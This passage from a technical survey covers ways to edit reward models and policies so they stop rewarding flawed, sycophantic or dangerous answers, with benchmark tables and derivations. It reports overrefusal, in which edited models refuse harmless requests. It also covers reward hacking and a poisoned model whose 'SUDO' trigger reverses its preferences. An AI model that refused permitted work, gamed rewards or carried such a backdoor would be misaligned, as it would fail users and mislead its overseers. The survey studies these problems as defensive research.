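The last step holds because $w\cdot d$ is negative for pairs the model gets wrong. This is the smallest Euclidean edit to a head, with margin $m = (\alpha-1)\,|w\cdot d|$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ produces a tie on the average pair, so the good answer leads only if $\alpha > 1$. In the two-weight example, where the original gap was −0.6, the edit that gave the safe answer a lead of 0.2 corresponds to $\alpha = 1.33$. At $\alpha = 2$, the lead is as large as the original deficit.

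When there are several types of flaw, HARVE multiplies each average gap by $1-\alpha$. A quadratic programme that required leads of at least this size would never need a larger edit than HARVE's and could sometimes use a smaller one.

The safe answer's lead depends on how wrong the model originally was, because the developer sets $\alpha$ rather than the lead itself. In the drain example, an original gap of −0.5 and an $\alpha$ of 1.25 would give the safe answer a lead of 0.125. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal reference probabilities, the dangerous answer would still be 0.29 times as likely as the safe one. The guarantee also covers only the average pair, so individual pairs can stay wrong, especially if their difference vectors point in other directions.

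### RewardHackBench

To build and test the edits, Liu and colleagues made RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 answer pairs in 13 subcategories. Of these, 784 concern law, policy or compliance. For those pairs, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to include one flaw, and law students reviewed the results. The flaws include citing fake cases, leaving out part of a legal test, and deleting caveats such as "generally" or "in most cases". The rewritten answers are on average only 1% longer, so a preference for length can't explain much of the reward models' failure. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing benchmark for evaluators.

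The eight reward models have between 0.6 billion and 20 billion parameters. Before any edit, they score the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. The 20-billion-parameter model does worse than two much smaller ones. Some of the worst failures occur on pairs where the caveats have been deleted from the bad answer. GRM-Llama-3.2 scores the answer with the proper caveats higher only 21.4% of the time. These pairs are the most similar to the drain example, because the bad answer is confident and omits a warning.

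For each model, the researchers targeted the three or four legal subcategories on which it did worst. Each subcategory had about 20 training pairs, and the model misranked nine of them on average. Each edit therefore used 21 to 48 pairs. The researchers used another 79 pairs to help choose $\alpha$ and kept 967 for the test.

### Gains and losses

The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each model prefers the good answer. The fine-tuned models are the stronger of two versions the researchers trained for comparison.

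| Reward model | α | Targeted: original | Targeted: fine-tuned | Targeted: HARVE | Others: original | Others: fine-tuned | Others: HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 | 58.4 | 85.5 | 73.1 | 75.5 | 77.5 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 | 62.5 | 78.9 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 | 54.3 | 82.9 | 84.8 | 86.3 | 84.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | 1.25 | 75.1 | 76.9 | 92.4 | 85.5 | 86.1 | 86.5 |
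| RM-Mistral, 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 90.3 | 72.3 | 78.6 | 76.5 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 87.0 | 75.7 | 80.1 | 76.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8B | 1.10 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 84.4 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 89.6 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 88.4 | 82.8 | 83.1 | 80.9 |

Liu and colleagues report that the edit raised scores on the targeted subcategories by an average of 21.1 points, 13.7 more than fine-tuning did, and raised scores on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark covering chat, code, mathematics and safety, by 2.4 points. These averages don't match the scores they list for individual models, which give higher figures of 24.0, 16.6 and 5.3 points respectively. They also state that all eight models improved on the other subcategories, but the individual scores fall for three.

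The RM-Bench result warrants some caution. RM-Mistral gained 20.7 points, while the other seven models gained an average of 3.1. The researchers also looked at RM-Bench when choosing $\alpha$, so it isn't an independent test. They used only its hard pairs, in which the wrong answer is better presented. An edit that went too far and made the model penalize good presentation could raise this score while lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs.

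Several models also lost accuracy in particular areas. GRM-Llama-3.2 fell from 36.2% to 28.9% in mathematics but rose from 31.8% to 64.3% in chat. The smallest Skywork model fell from 44.2% to 37.1% in code. The 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 scored lower in chat, in mathematics and on both safety measures, but gained 12 points in code.

InternLM2's losses may come from the size of the edit. For one of its target flaws, the cosine between the head and the hacking direction is 0.68, so with $\alpha = 1.10$ the edit must be at least $1.10 \times 0.68$, or about three-quarters, of the head's length. Even a least-norm edit can be large if the flaw accounts for much of what the head rewards.

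### What the edit removes

Liu and colleagues also examined whether HARVE just removes a preference for polished style. They estimated a style direction by comparing long and short good answers, then split each hacking direction into parts parallel and perpendicular to it. On the targeted subcategories, removing style alone lowered the score by 0.8 points, removing the perpendicular part raised it by 5.3, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. They conclude that reward hacking comes from interacting directions.

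A simpler explanation is that the head is linear. Averaged over the pairs the model misranked, the effects of the two partial edits on the gap add up exactly to the effect of the full edit. Accuracy doesn't add up because it changes only when a gap crosses zero. Two partial edits can each leave most gaps just below zero, while the full edit moves many of them above it.

### The nearest test of danger

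RM-Bench scores safety separately for prompts that a model should refuse and prompts that it should answer. Accuracy on prompts to refuse rose in seven of the eight models, by 2.1 points on average. Accuracy on prompts to answer rose in six, by an average of 5.0 points, most of which came from RM-Mistral. InternLM2 1.8B got worse on both, falling from 92.6% to 90.1% on prompts to refuse and from 44.6% to 39.1% on prompts to answer.

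These are side effects of edits built from flawed legal answers. HARVE would accept pairs of safe and dangerous answers without changing the algorithm, but Liu and colleagues didn't try this. They also didn't train a policy on an edited model, which they list as a limitation.

### Fine-tuning on the same pairs

The obvious alternative to editing a reward model is to continue training it on a few corrective pairs. For this comparison, Liu and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. They mixed the 157 legal training pairs with either 471 or 785 ordinary preference pairs and made three passes through each mixture. The version with 785 ordinary pairs did at least as well as the other on every model's targeted subcategories, and its results are the ones shown above.

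Fine-tuning did clearly worse than HARVE on the targeted subcategories, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers tuned $\alpha$ separately for each model but fine-tuned every model with the same learning rate, $5\times10^{-6}$, which is low for LoRA. The larger mixture allowed only about 177 updates. Some models barely changed, so they may have needed more training. The corrective data also covered all eight legal subcategories, whereas HARVE used only the three or four worst ones.

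Fine-tuning did less damage to the subcategories that HARVE didn't target. The version fine-tuned with more ordinary data improved every model on them, by 2.2 points on average, compared with 1.0 for HARVE. Some of those subcategories were in the fine-tuning data, so fewer side effects don't fully explain the difference.

The comparison also leaves out the closest rival, because the fine-tuning kept the reward head frozen. For one comparison, the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the head is

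$$\nabla_w\big[-\log\sigma(w\cdot d)\big] = -\sigma(-w\cdot d)\,d.$$

Plain gradient descent on the head therefore adds positive multiples of $d$, which moves the head along the same line as the smallest edit. For a single wrong ranking, the two methods differ only in where they stop. With many pairs, they can take different paths, and it would be useful to know which has fewer side effects on real heads.

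### Which preferences a single direction can remove

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove directions from the internal vector instead of the head. To find a direction $p$, they average the vectors of answers with some property, subtract the average for answers without it, and scale the result to length 1. They then replace $h$ by $h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$. For a linear head this is the same as editing the weights, since

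$$w\cdot\big(h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p\big) = \big(w - \alpha\,(w\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot h.$$

Across five reward models, the method reduced biases related to length and expressed uncertainty, and in some models it also reduced a bias towards answers in certain positions. The uncertainty result matters for safety because all five models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. Adding such a phrase to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Removing the direction reduced this penalty in every model.

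Removing the directions for all three biases together had little effect on ordinary rankings. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The claim of no significant harm rests on a statistical test that allowed for a loss of up to 5 points, but the measured loss was 0.8 points.

The length edit also worked in best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes several answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. With 64 answers per question, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general prompts. On school mathematics problems, the selected answers were right 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%.

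The right edit strength differed between models. Fein and colleagues measured how well a model's preference for the words "low", "medium" or "high" confidence correlated with the answer's correctness. For one Skywork model, removing the confidence directions with $\alpha = 1$ raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but $\alpha = 1.5$ reduced it to 0.01. For another, $\alpha = 1$ lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13. Since HARVE uses values from 1.10 to 2.50, its edits could easily remove useful information too.

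This method did not work for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models favored the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or doing other harm. The network seems to represent both kinds of agreement along much the same direction, in which case no edit to the head can separate them.

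An unsafe preference could well behave more like sycophancy than like a preference for length, in which case a developer couldn't remove it by editing the reward model's head alone. Length is visible in the form of an answer, but the danger of an answer about unclogging a drain depends on which chemicals it names and how they react together.

### Removing several biases, and training a policy on the result

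Three of the HARVE researchers took part in a later project with a similar edit. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, weaken the head's dependence on named attributes of an answer, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They train an encoder to produce a number $z_a$ that tracks attribute $a$, and compute its covariance with the internal vector, $C_a = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z_a)$. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the edit is

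$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C_a}{|C_a|^2}\,C_a.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the covariance between the new score and $z_a$, which equals $w'\cdot C_a$, is zero, so the score no longer varies linearly with the attribute on the source data. By the same reasoning as for a single comparison, this is the smallest Euclidean edit that removes the linear dependence. The researchers also trained a decoder, which turns the encoder's numbers back into a difference between two answers' internal vectors. Editing along the decoder's direction for each attribute gained only about half a point on each of three benchmarks, compared with 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points for the covariance direction.

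The researchers choose each $\lambda$ to have as large an effect as possible without lowering accuracy on held-out comparisons by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by their influence on the scores and combines the edits for up to four of them. This doesn't require data on which answers people preferred.

The table gives average accuracy over five reward models. RRM augments the training data to make the reward model less sensitive to superficial features. The targeted fine-tuning uses answers the researchers rewrote to change one attribute at a time.

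| Benchmark | Original | RRM fine-tuning | Targeted fine-tuning | Combined head edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.7% | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.9% |

Editing scored higher on average, but RRM did better on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models, by 1.6 and 3.7 points. The edited models were still right only about half the time on Arena-StyleConflict. All three benchmarks concentrate on pairs in which surface features are misleading, so they are less informative about how an edit affects ordinary comparisons.

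Unlike the HARVE study, this one includes policies trained on an edited reward model. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train each of two small language models against both the original and the edited version of RM-Mistral. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10. It also scored them for needless verbosity and sycophancy, with lower scores being better.

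| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

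In both cases the original reward made the policy wordier and more sycophantic, and the edited reward prevented most or all of this without lowering quality. This is good evidence that an edit to the head can survive policy training, at least for style. The drop in sycophancy doesn't really contradict Fein and colleagues' findings. They tested whether a reward model sides with a user who is factually wrong, while Claude Sonnet 5 judged the general tone and content of answers that were seldom sycophantic to begin with.

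### Sparse autoencoders

The directions used so far come from averaging, and an average can mix several things together. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network trained to copy the internal vectors of a larger one, passing each vector through a much longer list of numbers called features. The encoder computes the features and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d.$$

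Training rewards accurate copying but allows only a few features to be active at a time, either by penalising the sum of their values or by keeping only the largest ones. A vector of 2,048 numbers might become 16,384 features, of which 64 are nonzero. Each feature then often corresponds to something people can recognise, such as a refusal or a particular topic. Column $j$ of $W_d$ is the direction that feature $j$ adds to the internal vector, so lowering $z_j$ removes some of that direction.

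Unlike an edit to the head, suppressing a feature should leave an answer's score alone if the feature isn't active in it.

*SteerRM* (2026) suppresses features that respond strongly and consistently to differences in style. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs by an average of 7.3 points while preserving overall performance. Features linked to formatting were mostly in the early layers.

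### Suppressing features that reverse a ranking

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies a different fault, in which small changes to the wording reverse a correct ranking. It tests three such changes. The first uses GPT-4o to reword the parts of both answers that affect the score most. The second appends a warning to the better answer and praise to the worse one. The third puts the word "SUDO" in the prompt to trigger a backdoor, a hidden rule planted during training by poisoning 10% of the data. The backdoor makes the model reverse its preferences.

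To find the features responsible, the method compares their average values with and without the change:

$$\text{score}(j) = \mathbb{E}\big[z_j(\text{changed})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[z_j(\text{original})\big].$$

It selects the 200 features that rise most, out of 16,384. During scoring, it replaces the internal vector at layer 12 by the autoencoder's copy and multiplies the selected features by a factor $\eta$, which is zero or slightly negative:

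$$h' = \hat h + \sum_{j\in A}(\eta-1)\,z_j\,w_j.$$

Here $A$ is the set of selected features and $w_j$ is the decoder direction for feature $j$.

A second approach adds a learned correction, computed from all the features, to the final score and leaves the internal vector unchanged. Its loss trains the correction to restore the right ranking on changed pairs by a margin of 1 and, much as in PBRR, penalises any correction on unchanged pairs.

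The table shows results for pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The researchers tested only pairs that the model ranked correctly before the change and wrongly after it, so the unrepaired model scores 100% on the unchanged versions and 0% on the changed ones. "General" is accuracy on RewardBench 2, with the unrepaired model's score in brackets.

| Model and change | Suppression: unchanged | Suppression: changed | Suppression: general | Correction: unchanged | Correction: changed | Correction: general |
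|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama 8B, rewording | 85.8% | 29.5% | 81.4% (87.0%) | 93.8% | 20.5% | 87.1% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B, added phrases | 83.9% | 25.2% | 81.3% (87.0%) | 96.1% | 81.3% | 86.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen 4B, rewording | 76.8% | 44.0% | 59.6% (83.0%) | 93.5% | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen 4B, added phrases | 74.8% | 60.5% | 57.9% (83.0%) | 93.9% | 95.2% | 82.6% |
| Poisoned model, backdoor | 95.6% | 95.1% | 41.3% (41.8%) | 97.7% | 21.3% | 41.5% |

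The learned correction is clearly better for added phrases and does almost no harm elsewhere. Neither method does well against rewording. In a control experiment on the poisoned model, suppressing 200 random features repaired 34.8% of the reworded pairs, and suppressing the selected ones repaired 35.4%. Selecting features therefore made almost no difference for rewording, although it clearly mattered for the backdoor, where suppressing random features repaired only 14.1%.

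Suppression lowered the Qwen model's general accuracy by more than 20 points. In the rewording experiment, accuracy in mathematics fell from 73.2% to 37.2%, while accuracy on safety rose slightly, from 92.0% to 93.1%. The copying step is one likely cause. The layers after layer 12 receive $\hat h$ instead of $h$ even when no selected feature is active, and the autoencoder learned only from conversations in the Anthropic data, which probably contain little mathematics. The learned correction avoids this problem because it leaves the original vector in place.

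Of these experiments, the backdoor result comes closest to removing an unsafe preference. When the prompt contained the trigger word, the poisoned model preferred the responses that people had rated as more harmful, and suppressing 200 features reversed nearly all of these rankings with few side effects. However, the researchers needed examples containing the trigger, which a developer who had downloaded a poisoned model wouldn't have. Many of the pairs may also contain no truly dangerous answer, since Kumar and colleagues rarely found pairs in this dataset where a safe response beat an unsafe one.

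Corrections also carried over only partly to new kinds of change. On the Skywork-Llama model, the learned correction repaired 81.3% of pairs with familiar phrases and 68.7% of pairs with phrases that shared no vocabulary with the familiar ones. All the baselines in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* leave the reward model frozen, so the comparisons don't show whether fine-tuning on the same pairs would have worked better.

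### Using safety features to repair the data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, use a sparse autoencoder to decide which comparisons to change, and then train the reward model again. They start with two reward models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 comparisons from safety datasets. For each feature, they add up its activity over all the preferred responses, $h_i^+$, and over all the rejected ones, $h_i^-$, and compute

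$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$

where $C$ is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rates the features with the largest $|s_i|$ for relevance to safety. The researchers keep 32 that receive the top rating.

The method gives each comparison a safety score. For each response, it adds the activity of the features that favour preferred responses, subtracts the activity of those that favour rejected ones, and divides by the response's length. The score is the preferred response's result minus the rejected one's. A comparison with a high score strongly teaches safety, while one with a low score may teach the opposite.

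GPT-4o's descriptions don't reliably indicate whether a feature should count for or against a response. It described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful material, yet the feature is more active in preferred responses, perhaps because safe responses often name the harm they decline to help with. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the sign from the data, but a developer who suppressed features based on their descriptions could easily make a reward model less safe.

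To test the scores, the researchers first used them to do damage. They reversed the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons and trained new models.

| Labels reversed, 1-billion-parameter model | Safety, chosen by *SAFER* | Safety, chosen at random | Chat, chosen by *SAFER* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| 0.5% | 83.1% | 93.2% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 71.8% | 92.8% | 91.3% |

About 500 well-chosen labels lowered safety accuracy by nine points, while ten times as many random ones had no effect. Changing the training data therefore looks more promising than it would if every comparison counted equally, because a few hundred well-chosen comparisons among 100,000 can shift the rankings for a whole category.

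Repair had a smaller effect. Dropping the 4% of comparisons with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. Dropping 4% at random gave 93.0% and 94.3%, respectively. Chat accuracy rose slightly in both models. The gain is believable because *SAFER* beat random removal at every fraction tested. However, 4% was the best of the five fractions, and *SAFER*'s advantage at the others was often only about one percentage point.

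The method is also far from a small edit. It requires training an autoencoder on 100 million tokens and then a new reward model from scratch, which can change every score. But it can find suspect comparisons that no one has flagged, whereas HARVE needs examples of each flaw in advance. Shi and colleagues only dropped the low-scoring comparisons, though correcting the label would be a more direct repair when a comparison does mark the dangerous answer as preferred.

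## Experiments on language models edited without a separate reward model

Developers often train a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, so they have no reward head to edit and must correct the policy itself. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues. In DPO, the policy defines an implicit reward, so changing the policy also changes that reward.

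### The reward inside a policy

The policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Write $Z(x)$ for the sum that normalises it. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two of them. Substituting the rest into the cross-entropy loss gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

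$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

A developer can compute every term in this loss and minimise it by gradient descent, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The policy's implicit reward is $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the drain example, the policy trained with $\beta = 1$ has implicit rewards of 0.49 for the dangerous answer, −0.01 for the safe one and −1.01 for the refusal. Each is the original score minus 1.51, so the dangerous answer still scores 0.5 higher than the safe one.

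The formula applies regardless of how the policy was produced. An edit that turns $\pi$ into $\pi'$ changes the implicit reward by $\beta\log(\pi'/\pi)$. The size of that change depends on $\beta$, though, and editing a policy by hand doesn't determine a value for $\beta$.

Side effects are also harder to predict than with a reward head. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and each term depends nonlinearly on the weights, so there is no simple formula for how an edit affects other responses.

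### Projecting out a toxic subspace

Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, edit a policy's weights directly. Their method, ProFS, targets toxic language such as swearing and insults, not dangerous advice. It starts with pairs of sentences, one toxic and one not, and treats each chosen layer as follows:

1. Run both sentences through the model and subtract the non-toxic sentence's internal vector from the toxic one's.
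2. Remove from each difference the part that lies along $\mu$, the average non-toxic vector, which mostly represents common words and punctuation. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix $T$.
3. Use a singular value decomposition to find the $k$ directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ that account for most of $T$.
4. Replace the weight matrix $W$ by

$$W' = (I-P)\,W, \qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^\top.$$

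Here $W$ is the matrix that maps the output of the layer's feed-forward block into the internal vector. After the edit, the block can't add anything in the $k$ directions. Uppaal and colleagues used $k = 2$ for GPT-2 medium and $k = 10$ for larger models, and edited only the middle and later layers. In GPT-2, the first two directions correspond to swear words and insults and the next two to general topics such as politics, so a larger $k$ would start to remove useful content.

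Like the projection of a reward head, this edit is the smallest Euclidean change to $W$ that removes its output along the chosen directions. But it constrains only directions inside the network, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular safe response will become more likely than a dangerous one.

Step 2 turned out to be essential. Without it, GPT-2's toxicity fell to 9.9%, but the model produced mostly nonsense.

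### Results, and how much data they took

The table compares ProFS, which used 500 pairs, with DPO trained on 2,000. Toxicity is a classifier's average score for the model's continuations of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text. Capability is average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tasks.

| Model | Toxicity: original | Toxicity: DPO | Toxicity: ProFS | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: ProFS | Capability: original | Capability: ProFS |
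|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0% | 36.4% | 26.8% | 29.7 | 32.5 | not measured | not measured |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 36.4% | 30.4% | 7.5 | 8.0 | 64.2% | 63.6% |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.5% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 8.2 | 8.8 | 63.6% | 63.2% |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5% | 45.3% | 43.5% | 14.7 | 13.8 | 51.6% | 51.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3% | 43.7% | 37.4% | 13.2 | 14.5 | 51.9% | 52.5% |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO did in four of the five models. On GPT-2, ProFS reduced toxicity greatly with 50 pairs and somewhat with only 5. *A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models* (2025), by another team, also found that ProFS lowers toxicity, but recommends its own method over ProFS.

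DPO does much better with more data. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 medium and Mistral 7B on 24,576 pairs, which cut toxicity by just over 60% in both models. ProFS cut it by 44% in GPT-2 medium and 28% in Mistral 7B. The comparison is rough because the two groups' unedited models had somewhat different scores, but it suggests that ProFS has an advantage only when pairs are scarce.

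The rise in GPT-2's perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5 is also larger than it looks. It means the average log-probability of a token of ordinary text falls by 0.09. The log-probability of a 100-token passage therefore falls by 9, which makes the passage about 8,000 times less likely. DPO raises perplexity only to 29.9, which lowers the same passage's log-probability by about 0.5.

### Why mislabelled pairs do no harm

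Uppaal and colleagues reversed the labels of up to half the pairs. DPO got worse, while ProFS hardly changed. The reason is that the directions $v_i$ depend only on

$$T^\top T = \sum_j t_j t_j^\top,$$

where $t_j$ is the difference vector for pair $j$. Reversing a label changes $t_j$ to $-t_j$, and the two minus signs cancel. (It also changes which sentences go into $\mu$, evidently with little effect.)

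This robustness has a drawback, because ProFS finds the directions along which the two kinds of sentence differ without using the information about which kind is toxic. Reversing every label would leave the removed subspace almost unchanged. Removing these directions works for swearing, which a model can usually do without, but a model may need the directions that separate safe advice from dangerous advice.

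### How closely the edit resembles DPO

Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step. They consider a simplified model in which the score for the next token $y$ is $w_y^\top W x$, where $x$ is the internal vector and $w_y$ the output vector for that token. Apart from a constant factor, the first DPO gradient with respect to $W$ is

$$\sum_i \big(w_{y_i^+}\,(x_i^+)^\top - w_{y_i^-}\,(x_i^-)^\top\big),$$

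where plus marks the toxic sentence and minus the other one. Both methods therefore work from differences between toxic and non-toxic sentences. DPO averages them, so it needs many pairs before the noise cancels, while the singular value decomposition picks out the directions they share.

To test the link, they measured the fraction of the real first gradient $G$ that lies in the toxic subspace, as $\|PG\|/\|G\|$. For a random matrix in GPT-2 medium, this ratio would be about 0.04, because the subspace has 2 of 1,024 dimensions. The DPO gradient's ratio was well above this, especially in later layers and with more pairs. But the plotted ratios stay below one half, so at least three-quarters of the gradient's squared length lies outside the subspace. Some of that is presumably noise, as the theory predicts, but some may be useful signal that ProFS discards. The test also covers only the first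 of DPO's many steps.

### The cost of editing without training

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of methods that change a model's behaviour without gradient-based training. It reviewed 27 papers, and ProFS was the only method among them that edits weights. Si, Li and colleagues left ProFS out of their experiments because it mainly targets toxic text, which they considered outside their definition of safety. An independent test of how much ProFS reduces a model's usefulness and robustness would therefore still help.

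Their closest results concern activation editing, which changes the internal vectors while the model runs. They tested it on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The tests covered harmful requests, truthfulness, bias, open-ended answers, multiple-choice knowledge, two kinds of automated attack, refusal of harmless requests, and whether a watermark in the text survived. The table shows some of the results for Mistral. Its first two edits add a fixed direction to the internal vectors, and its last two use projections.

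| Edit | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | Multiple choice (MMLU) | Success of GCG attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 9% | 8.18 | 55.6% | 78.0% |
| Towards refusal | 75.0% | 19% | 5.59 | 55.6% | 39.0% |
| Sycophancy direction | 79.0% | 18% | 1.74 | 55.6% | 33.0% |
| Projection for truthfulness | 67.0% | 7% | 7.90 | 55.7% | 80.5% |
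| Projection against bias | 51.0% | 4% | 5.07 | 56.5% | 84.0% |

Steering towards refusal halved the attack's success, but it also doubled refusals of harmless requests and sharply lowered the quality of open-ended answers. The multiple-choice score reflected none of this damage. Uppaal and colleagues measured capability with similar tasks, so the small changes they found don't rule out worse open-ended answers.

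Settings also transferred badly between models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the projection against bias reduced refusals of harmful requests from 90.5% to 7.0% and the open-ended score from 7.50 to 1.01. Si and colleagues detect refusals by looking for set phrases, so a model that writes nonsense counts as complying. The drop in refusals probably reflects incoherent output more than harmful answers.

### Changing the comparisons so that unsafe answers lose

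A developer can also leave the weights to DPO and correct the comparisons. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start with comparisons of helpfulness in which every response also carries a label, safe or unsafe. They apply three rules:

- If the winner is safe, keep the comparison.
- If the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, discard the comparison.

They then run DPO on the result. The rules in effect give every unsafe response a reward of $-\infty$, so the optimal policy assigns unsafe responses zero probability, just as the KL repair with an absolute rule does.

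The last rule excludes comparisons between two unsafe responses, because keeping such a comparison would teach the policy to prefer one of them. An earlier version of the method, from Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), kept these comparisons.

No trained network reaches $-\infty$, so it is useful to know how far a finite penalty $C$ goes. Suppose that rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ and that the reference policy gives safe responses a total probability of at least $\delta$ on every prompt. The optimal policy's probability of an unsafe response is then at most $\epsilon$ if

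$$C \ge (r_{\max}-r_{\min}) + \beta\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

For the drain scores at $\beta = 1$, with $\delta = 2/3$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, a penalty of 7.7 is enough.

Kim and colleagues also subtract a number $\Delta$ inside the sigmoid when a safe response is compared with an unsafe one. The gap between them then has to exceed $\Delta$ before the loss becomes small, so training widens the gap more strongly and for longer. This doesn't change the theoretical optimum, where the gap is already infinite. In practice, very large values such as $\Delta = 50$ made answers less helpful.

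### What the changed comparisons achieved

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The table shows results on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the answers.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe prompts handled safely |
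|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, dropping pairs with an unsafe winner | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF (separate reward and cost models) | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Dropping the bad comparisons helped far less than swapping them. This supports correcting the comparisons that *SAFER* finds rather than discarding them, at least when someone has already labelled each response as safe or unsafe.

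GPT-4 rated every SafeDPO response in the main test as harmless. Five human annotators were stricter, giving the model a safety score of 0.943 on 100 of the questions, close to Safe RLHF's 0.932 and far above the 0.43 of the model before preference training. Helpfulness fell from 0.868 to 0.499 for SafeDPO. Some of this fall is intended, since many of the questions ask for something harmful and the original model often helped. SafeDPO also refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which is more clearly a fault because it should have answered them.

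### The same loss for robots

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) adapts DPO to simulated robots and vehicles. It starts with a policy that earns high rewards but breaks a safety limit, along with 100 safe and 20 unsafe trajectories. Unlike SafeDPO, it doesn't swap comparisons.

DPO compares two actions in the same state, but recorded trajectories rarely visit exactly the same state twice. PREFINE therefore takes a state and action from a recorded trajectory and samples a second action for that state from the current policy. It treats the recorded action as preferred if the trajectory was safe and the sampled action as preferred if it was unsafe. The loss also includes an imitation term, $-\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, for actions from the safe trajectories.

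This labelling is crude because the sampled action may be just as safe or unsafe as the recorded one. Verma and colleagues report that about 62% of the comparisons were still mislabelled late in training on one task and 38% on another. The imitation term partly makes up for this. When they removed it, the robot's return collapsed within the first 10,000 steps.

The table gives results for some of the 12 tasks and the averages over all 12. A normalised cost of at most 1 counts as safe.

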